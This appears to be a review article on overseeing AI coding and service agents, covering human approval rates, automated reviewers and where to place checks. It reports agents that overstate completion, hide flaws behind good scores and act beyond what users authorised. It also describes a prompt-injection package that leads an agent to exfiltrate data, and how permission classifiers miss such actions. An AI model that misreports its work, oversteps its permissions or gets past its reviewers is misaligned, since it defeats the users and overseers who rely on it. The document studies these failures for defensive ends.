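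An action claim, such as "I sent the payment", needs a link to the matching tool call, while an outcome claim, such as "the customer has the money", needs a link to whatever checked the outcome. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark outcome claims with no such check in the log.

The agent's account is still useful, particularly when the agent reports a problem. In one part of *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports were claims that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. A reviewer can therefore trust "I couldn't find the youth price" more than "I checked all the prices".

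The record should also show whether the final answer came from an agent or from the surrounding software. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the managing agent, and the surrounding software then produced the final answer. A reviewer who mistook that answer for the agent's conclusion would search for the reasoning behind it and find none.

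### Making the agent check its report

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) describes the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a method that makes an agent compare its work with recorded evidence before it reports. Fixed rules, with no model involved, split the record of a run into small units, each containing a request, the agent's actions and its response. The rules also group related units by task, and each unit links to the original record.

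Sun and colleagues built the method into Codex, where software outside the model triggers three kinds of review:

- **Before the work.** When the agent reads a plan that it intends to carry out, it checks whether the plan leaves open a choice that could change the result. If so, it asks the user.
- **After a change of course.** If a tool has failed or the agent has departed from the plan in an important way, it compares what it did with what the user asked for before it ends its response.
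- **Before reporting results.** If the agent has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes, it checks whether the evidence supports its conclusion. The user can change both thresholds.

At the start of a review, the software saves a checkpoint of the code and gives the agent a checklist. The agent must inspect the relevant code, settings, data sources and logs rather than rely only on a summary, a successful command or an overall score. It then records its assessment, the evidence for it and what remains to be done. The software enforces when the review happens, but the agent still judges its own work.

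Sun and colleagues tested this on five research tasks adapted from publicly documented problems, running Codex once with the reviews and once without:

| What the evidence showed | Codex without reviews | Codex with reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The plan didn't say whether accuracy or recall mattered more | Chose accuracy and explained the choice afterwards | Asked the user first |
| Backup code had changed how the experiment used random numbers | Reported the same settings as before | Corrected the code and ran the experiment again |
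| Eight of 80 added training examples were altered copies of the validation records used to score the model | Reported an improvement | Disclosed the overlap and kept the original version |
| A check of a live service had used only stored responses | Reported that the check had passed | Reported that the live connection was untested |
| One method had a single trial and the other had at least 99 | Declared the second method better | Warned that the comparison was uneven |

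The reviews exposed the problem in all five cases. In the last three, the ordinary results looked good, so a person reading only the scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem. But the researchers chose tasks with known faults and ran each version once. They also didn't test whether a plain instruction to double-check would have worked just as well.

A larger test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight models read each session up to the objection and tried to identify the decision the user should have checked. With the evidence graph, all eight cited a relevant piece of evidence more often. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 60% of sessions, up from 48%, and the best models reached 61%.

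False alarms remained a problem. In a related test, half of the sessions contained a decision that the user needed to hear about. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of those sessions and 16% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of those sessions and 84% of the others, so its warnings would give a user almost no help in telling the two kinds apart.

Sun and colleagues also examined how three of the models failed on the 100 sessions. In every failure, the relevant evidence was in the model's input, but the model misjudged the decision or described it incompletely. People in the Microsoft studies made the same kind of mistake when they missed errors even though the relevant screenshot was available.

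Checking the claims an agent has made may be easier than spotting decisions it never mentioned. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record and looks for specific faults, such as a result that belongs to another version. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. A reviewer could use such a checker to decide which parts of a report to open first, though it can't verify anything the software didn't record.

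### Tracing a correct result to its rule

An agent can do everything it reports and still reach the right result for the wrong reason. Suppose it correctly refunds the $180 but cites a holiday returns policy that expired in January. The same mistake could give the next customer the wrong amount. If the policy later changes, the shop also can't tell which refunds relied on the old version.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested how often an agent chooses the right action but cites the wrong authority for it. A small model, Phi-4, handled five invented company decisions three times each, using a collection of policies, drafts, expired waivers and research notes. It chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited documents that didn't govern the decision. For example, it cited a research note with no authority for a proposal to use biometric data, even though it had been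 instructed to reject such notes and the documents' status was visible.

Salas then added a step in which the model first judged which documents applied. None of the 15 runs cited an irrelevant document when this step ran only in cases the model had flagged as needing it, but two did when it ran in every case. The step used more model calls, so the improvement may come from the additional work rather than from keeping a record of the applicable rule.

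Salas's system, MATRIX, stores the policies and facts behind each decision and keeps a task open until separate evidence meets the task's definition of done. In a test about approving a new supplier, the agent declared the work complete although one required document lacked valid evidence. MATRIX kept the task open until it received a countersigned version. When a privacy policy changed, MATRIX used these records to find the one task of six that depended on it. A system without those links also handled the change safely, but it repeated all six tasks.

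These tests are small, and Salas wrote both the cases and the system. In a harder test, Salas applied a fixed rule about which documents a complete file must contain to 30 files that other AI models had prepared without seeing the rule. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete files but also all seven complete ones. The software had applied the rule correctly, but the rule was wrong for those files. Before a shop lets such a rule block refunds, it should run the rule on old cases that its clerks have already judged complete and count how many it would have blocked.

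## How often do reviewers catch a bad action?

One way to measure how often reviewers catch bad actions is to plant known faults, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on people using its coding agent, and most approved the bad action.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and answer its approval requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

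The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer decides instead of the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The head-to-head counts imply this breakdown:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

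The testers would have added very little to the automated reviewer. It allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers caught only six of those. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers. People who quickly approve everything get through more requests, so they may have made up a larger share of the later group. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

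Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### What approval rates can show

Companies rarely run experiments like this, but they can easily count how many requests people approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

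The rate alone can't show that, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose two reviewers each answer 10,000 requests, of which 100 are bad. The careful reviewer catches every bad request and also refuses some harmless ones, perhaps because another approach would be better. The inattentive reviewer catches bad requests at about the testers' rate:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
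|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 100 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 200 of 9,900 | 286 of 9,900 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A perfect reviewer who refused only the bad requests would approve 99%, more than either of the other two reviewers. A company has to know which requests were bad to tell these reviewers apart.

The figure for plans shows that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes, but not that they would notice more dangers in a plan than in a command. Revising plans is normal, and someone may reject one just because they want a different design. By the time the agent requests approval for a command, the user has often settled on an approach and has less to disagree with. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. A controlled comparison would put the same fault into a plan and a command, then randomly assign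 people to review one or the other.

Users' settings are better evidence that approval requests are a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% with a rule that allows any command, and another 43% with rules nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. It also found that 62% of users had bypassed approval altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval turned off.

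Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, where turning off approval is fairly safe, but Anthropic doesn't count them separately. In other settings, turning it off can lead to damaged files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. They suggest that users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

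A long run of approvals doesn't mean the reviewer wants looser settings. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. If a clerk approves 50 refunds in a row, the shop's software shouldn't stop sending refunds to the clerk for review on that basis.

### Limits of the experiment

The testers had nothing at stake. In a real project, a dangerous command might destroy a week's work or expose a customer's data, but in the experiment it could at worst have damaged an environment that existed only for the study. A tester who realised this might reasonably have approved almost anything. The testers also didn't know the project well, which would have made it harder to tell whether a command belonged there.

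Other features of the experiment should have made the command easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the replacement command probably had little to do with what the agent was doing. It's hard to say whether these features outweighed the ones that made the command harder to catch. The result is good evidence that people can approve a plainly dangerous request, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch one on their own production server.

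People caught more in the two experiments with approval requests described earlier:

| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with a short description of each action | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did, which may have kept them more alert. But the people, actions and screens also differed, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from how often bad requests appeared.

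The catch rate also depends on which bad actions a study uses. In Yan's study, most people allowed the call to the airport, but 27 of 34 refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Anthropic doesn't break down its results by command, so a few kinds of command that testers found especially hard to recognise could have lowered its average. The rate can also be very low when the agent misleads the user. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent deceived them.

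Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

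These users had real projects to protect, and the result still favoured the automated reviewer. However, they chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to serious harm in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its subscription plans, so it had a reason to show that manual approval worked badly and its replacement worked well. This makes the choice of test important, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

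Clearly dangerous commands are an easy test for an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version of its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but hadn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, largely because the reviewer didn't check file edits.

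A reviewer could also score 100% in the August experiment by blocking every command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode refused. Auto mode is unlikely to have got its score that way, because in Anthropic's March tests it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user, and still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These statements are consistent if careful reviewers catch far more than the testers did, but the experiment didn't measure careful reviewers separately. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most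 of its Claude apps, although the August data covered only Claude Code.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

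Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and a human reviewer would probably struggle to catch it too, since the command looks like ordinary setup. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

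### Defects that pass the checks

Unlike people approving commands, who must decide quickly, people reviewing finished code can read it, run it and ask questions, but they still often miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a *silent defect* in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

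The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The programmers checked the code, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would, because the code would return $50 instead of zero.

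| How far the programmers got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Had a silent defect to find | 71 |
| Did any checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The programmers fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest loss came from the 23 tasks in which they did only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they had the evidence but misread it.

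The catch rate varied greatly by task. Nine of 12 programmers fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent's scheduling code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Programming skill also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such link for experience with agents.

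The programmers were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed, so asking how confident they were wouldn't have helped a manager find the misses. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have been somewhat more useful. The sixteen programmers who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed.

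A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and different tasks appeared in different positions. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but programmers did about equally well overall before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat the short-lived effect as suggestive.

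The improvement between rounds was clearer. After seeing their results from the first three tasks, the programmers fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more likely to expose the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Practice may explain some of this, and one programmer reported checking more carefully after suspecting a trap. If a shop plants bad refunds to test its clerks, telling them which ones they missed might have a similar benefit.

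These were short laboratory tasks with defects the researchers had chosen, so 39% isn't a general catch rate for code review. One programmer also described putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, a problem that also affects Anthropic's experiment.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

A developer can review an agent's code thoroughly and still miss something the agent did while writing it. A command might delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about reviewing agents' code and reviewing their actions.

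Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups are too small to rule out a moderate real difference.

Developers were somewhat more cautious about sensitive actions. About 21% often let the agent read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look, compared with 36% for access to the internet or outside services. Those who compared code before and after the agent's changes were less likely to allow four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look.

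Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who reported no such incident or practice. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They can't tell which came first, and people may have learned about the risks after forming the habit. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

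Developers still used approval before risky actions more than any other safeguard, and 63% required approval or a warning. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents had done. A developer who approves a harmful command without reading it may therefore have no record that would reveal the mistake later.

The survey measures reported habits, so it can't show how many bad actions these developers missed. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, and developers who had already allowed some actions in their settings would have seen fewer requests. Wu and colleagues also discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions, mainly because people had answered too quickly, more than once or incompletely.

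### Fatigue, automation bias and lost practice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. The programmers who treated a passed check as proof of correct code fit this description well. Anthropic's testers may have shown the same bias, but they could also have approved the command because they were tired, didn't understand it or didn't care what happened to the test environment. Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling some testers that a colleague, rather than an agent, had proposed the command.

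If fatigue were the main problem, people should do better when they see fewer requests. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests fatigue, but in Yan's study, people who saw fewer requests did no better. The group that reviewed all 18 actions refused 60% of the seven that went beyond the task. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out for review, including all seven that went beyond the task, and refused 54% of those seven. However, the sessions took only about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

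Bainbridge's 1983 account of the irony of automation included two problems: automated systems are hard to monitor, and people lose practice at stepping in. The new results support the point about monitoring. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. The programmers' poor results after a correct task fit the same pattern, although that evidence is thin.

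The experiment didn't test whether people lose their skills by relying on agents. Such a loss could lead reviewers to miss more silent defects, since advanced programmers caught more of them than beginners did. Another interviewee complained of getting "rusty" from generating everything with AI. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to measure this loss, but the programmers in this experiment completed only six short tasks.

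## Which steps should stop for a person when attention is limited?

A handful of agents can send more approval requests than one person has time to review carefully. Suppose ten agents each send 12 approval requests an hour. If the reviewer spends 35 seconds on each, the 120 requests need 70 minutes of review every hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, the reviewer is 80 minutes behind, with about 137 requests waiting.

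These numbers are illustrative, but 35 seconds is close to what Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took when the request included the user's limit and the evidence. With only a short description, they took about 16 seconds. At that speed the reviewer would need 33 minutes of each hour, but volunteers working that fast approved more than half of the unsafe requests. An organisation in this position has to decide which actions can go ahead without human review.

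### Sorting actions by risk

The usual approach is to sort actions by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it affects people outside the organisation. In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond a limit the user has set.

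AWS divides actions into tiers. Agents can read data without approval, and one reviewer approves each low-risk change. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean a second reviewer or confirmation through a separate channel. For the online shop, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can the shop reverse it? | Does it affect outsiders? | Treatment |
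|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Very little | Nothing to reverse | No | Run |
| Add a note to an order | Small | Yes | No | Run and log |
| Refund $20 to the card that paid | Small | Sometimes | Yes | Run, up to a daily total |
| Refund $180 to a different account | Moderate, with a risk of fraud | Rarely | Yes | One reviewer |
| Email every customer about a product recall | Large | No | Yes | Two reviewers |

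The daily total is there because small actions add up. Fifty wrong refunds of $20 cost the shop $1,000, even though each one looks harmless. AWS recommends that the software check how often an agent makes a request, the time of day and any recent anomalies, as well as the type of action.

AWS also advises against letting a language model assign the tier if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent. A malicious web page could cause the model to mark a dangerous action as low-risk. Fixed rules should assign the tier, and they can use a model's assessment as an extra input.

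Following AWS's tiers exactly could still overwhelm the reviewer. If most of the 120 hourly requests are low-risk changes, reviewing each one would take almost as long as before. AWS allows standing approvals for routine work if each is revocable and limited to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource. For example, a standing approval could cover refunds of up to $20 to the original card, but not all refunds.

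An organisation can also relax approval as an agent builds up a good record, but the record has to be long. If one action in 100 is bad, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without a bad one. It takes about 300 good actions in a row to be 95% confident that the rate of bad actions is below 1%. Somebody also has to check those 300 properly, because bad actions that reviewers missed appear in the record as approved.

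### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help to decide individual cases. A review pays for itself when

*p × L × d > c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the reviewer prevents that loss, and *c* is the cost of the review, including any delay. If the organisation can recover part of the loss, *L* is what remains.

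Suppose that 1% of a company's large payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $10,000, and a review costs $20. Reviewing these payments saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents an average loss of $50 per review. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, prevents an average loss of $13.60, which is less than the review costs.

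The company should still protect these payments, because without a safeguard it loses an average of $100 on each one. It could give the reviewer better information, limit the size of payments, or have software compare the account number with the invoice.

The rule can also show how thorough a review should be. Suppose the shop's clerk earns $30 an hour and 2% of $180 refunds are wrong:

| | Cost | Share of wrong refunds caught | Average loss prevented | Net benefit |
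|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-second look | $0.29 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.51 |
| Five-minute check | $2.50 | 90% | $3.24 | $0.74 |

For a refund of $1,800, both reviews are worth their cost, but the five-minute check is the better choice because its net benefit is $29.90, compared with $17.71 for the other review. These catch rates are invented, and a shop would have to measure its own.

The rule has two weaknesses. It treats each request separately, although every extra request can make the reviewer less attentive to the others. It also requires a price for every loss, and there is no sensible price for something like exposing a patient's medical records. An organisation can decide that such actions always need a person's approval, or that agents may not take them at all.

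### Where to check a long task

An early mistake in a long task can spoil everything that follows, so the organisation also has to decide where to place the checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model for making that decision.

They began by watching eight people use agents for five tasks, such as booking travel and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result was wrong, people usually followed the same pattern:

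1. **Confirmation.** The user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis.** The user goes back through the steps to find the first error.
3. **Correction.** The user tells the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redoing.** The agent repeats the work from that step onward.

The model places checks to minimise the expected time this takes. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is:

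```
T[i, j] = time to confirm step j
        + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V[j]
        + sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
            P(the first error is at step m) ×
              ( time to diagnose steps i+1 to m
              + time to correct step m
              + time to redo steps m to j
              + V[m-1] )

V[i] = the smallest T[i, j] for any later step j
V[last step] = 0
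```

*V* is the expected remaining time if the user chooses all later checks optimally. A program calculates it backward from the end of the task. After an error at step *m*, the calculation returns to *V[m-1]* because the redone steps could also fail. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when they choose the checks because the user has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

A task with two steps shows how this works. Suppose that confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and that the agent gets each step right 85% of the time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the remaining time is:

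*V[1] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V[1])*, which gives *V[1]* = 1.53

With a single check at the end, the first error is at step 1 with probability 0.15, and at step 2 with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275:

*T[0,2] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V[0]) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + V[1])*

If this is the better plan, then *V[0]* equals *T[0,2]*, and both come to 2.39. With an earlier check after step 1, the time is:

*T[0,1] = 1 + 0.85 × V[1] + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V[0])* = 2.96

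The single check at the end is therefore faster. If the agent gets each step right only half the time, the earlier check wins:

| Accuracy per step | One check at the end | An earlier check after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | **2.39** | 2.96 |
| 50% | 8.25 | **8.00** |

The two plans differ in two cases. If both steps are correct, the earlier check wastes one unit of time. If step 1 is wrong, the earlier check saves one unit because the agent hasn't yet built step 2 on the mistake. At 85% accuracy, the first case happens 72% of the time and the second only 15%. At 50%, the figures are 25% and 50%. The two plans take equally long at about 62% accuracy. If redoing a step took five times as long as checking it, the earlier check would be slightly faster even at 85%.

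Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university, who supervised simulated agents through tasks of 8 to 16 steps in online shopping, photo editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, where the checks reduced the time by about 29%. They saved 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late.

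Everyday savings would probably be smaller because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. Participants didn't try any other schedule, such as one check halfway through, so the study can't show that people need the calculation. The model also assumes that users will recognise a wrong result when they check it, but people in the study of eight missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

A more basic limit is that the model minimises time rather than harm. An agent that pays the wrong account might need only two seconds to send a second payment to the right one, but that doesn't recover the first. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

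The paper's accuracy figures are also old. It cites success rates of about 30% on multi-step tasks and mentions GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are far behind current agents. With 99% accuracy in the two-step example, redoing a step would have to take 98 times as long as a check for the earlier check to save time. As agents improve, the paper's model will therefore move checks toward the end of a task, including checks that would have come before an irreversible action. The model is useful for deciding when to look at a draft or a partly finished website, but approval gates for payments should depend on the risk.

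### Do agents know when to ask?

People could set fewer fixed stops if agents reliably asked for help when something was unclear. Claude Code often asks for clarification, but not necessarily at the right moments.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", where two reservations matched the name. The agent couldn't reverse the action, so it should have asked which reservation the user meant. The researchers changed how much the search revealed about the second reservation and counted how often agents acted anyway. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

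| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a total of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave the total, the newest models always opened the second reservation and never cancelled either one. Most of the earlier agents could report the total when asked for it separately, but they often cancelled the reservation in front of them anyway.

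An agent can't tell when to ask a person if its tools don't return the information that would give it a reason to ask. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that if every search returns the same result whether one record matches or two, an agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. Telling it to be more careful can make it ask more often, but not more selectively. The researchers also tested an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search result included the total of two matches, the instruction reduced the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%, but it also made them act less often when only one record matched.

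It is better to improve the search. In a simulated retail service, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. After the researchers made the search require the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when there was only one customer. The shop's agent might not have refunded the wrong coffee machine if its search had returned both orders.

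Warnings should appear in the search results, where agents are more likely to heed them. When the only notice that the search returned the first match was in the tool's description, the newest models still acted in 38% to 81% of runs.

Users can help agents stop before a mistake by saying what they expect. When a user asked for a folder to be deleted, its record showed that it contained a file. Earlier agents that normally acted when such a claim was true went ahead in 28% of runs if the user wrongly said the folder was empty, compared with 67% if the user didn't say so. But a false statement that only one reservation existed raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%.

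The product's settings also affect how often an agent asks questions. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic encourages the agent to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them. Agents' questions are a useful addition to approval gates, but approval for a payment shouldn't depend on the agent noticing that it needs permission.

### Automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

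Claude Code's auto mode and its equivalent in Codex differ in what they check and when they stop. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex version as of May 2026.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need no review | Reading files and editing them in the project folder, with some exceptions | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Actions the reviewer checks | Most other commands, network requests and uses of outside tools | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
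| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, project instructions and tool calls, but not the results of those calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their results |
| Examples of blocked actions | Running downloaded code, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems | Sending secrets to untrusted sites, searching for passwords, destroying data |
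| When software stops relying on the reviewer | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user gets approval requests again | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

In Claude Code, the user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require approval from a person. Any remaining action that needs review goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow it. Anthropic built this classifier with two stages, and its March tests show what the second stage does:

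| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage rechecks everything the first stage blocked. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

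Anthropic also hides tool results and the agent's explanations from this classifier, so a malicious web page can't influence it directly and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. But the classifier then has less information. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. The Codex reviewer can see the search result and look up missing information, but it may also read an attacker's text.

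It's not clear which design is safer. In the outside test of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, compared with none against three Claude models in auto mode. Most of that gap probably comes from the underlying models, because the rates without an automated reviewer were 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% for the Claude models. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test.

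A blocked agent receives a reason and can look for a safer method, so few blocks reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use of Codex:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Stopped for the user | 3 |

At 35 seconds each, a person would need seven hours to review all 720 actions but less than two minutes to review the three. The benefit depends on the automated reviewer being right about the other 717. In tests with artificial examples, it caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by certain prompt injections.

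Automated reviewers did much worse in an outside test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that Claude Code's auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of one set of dangerous tasks. It also blocked 3.9% of the harmless counterparts, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Another automated reviewer, TS-Guard, blocked 39% of all commands in the same set of tasks but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks.

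In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of commands, but the commands were clearly dangerous. The other tasks may have involved commands that looked routine, like the `python3 setup.py` command above. If so, automated reviewers may catch obvious dangers well but struggle to predict what an ordinary-looking command will do.

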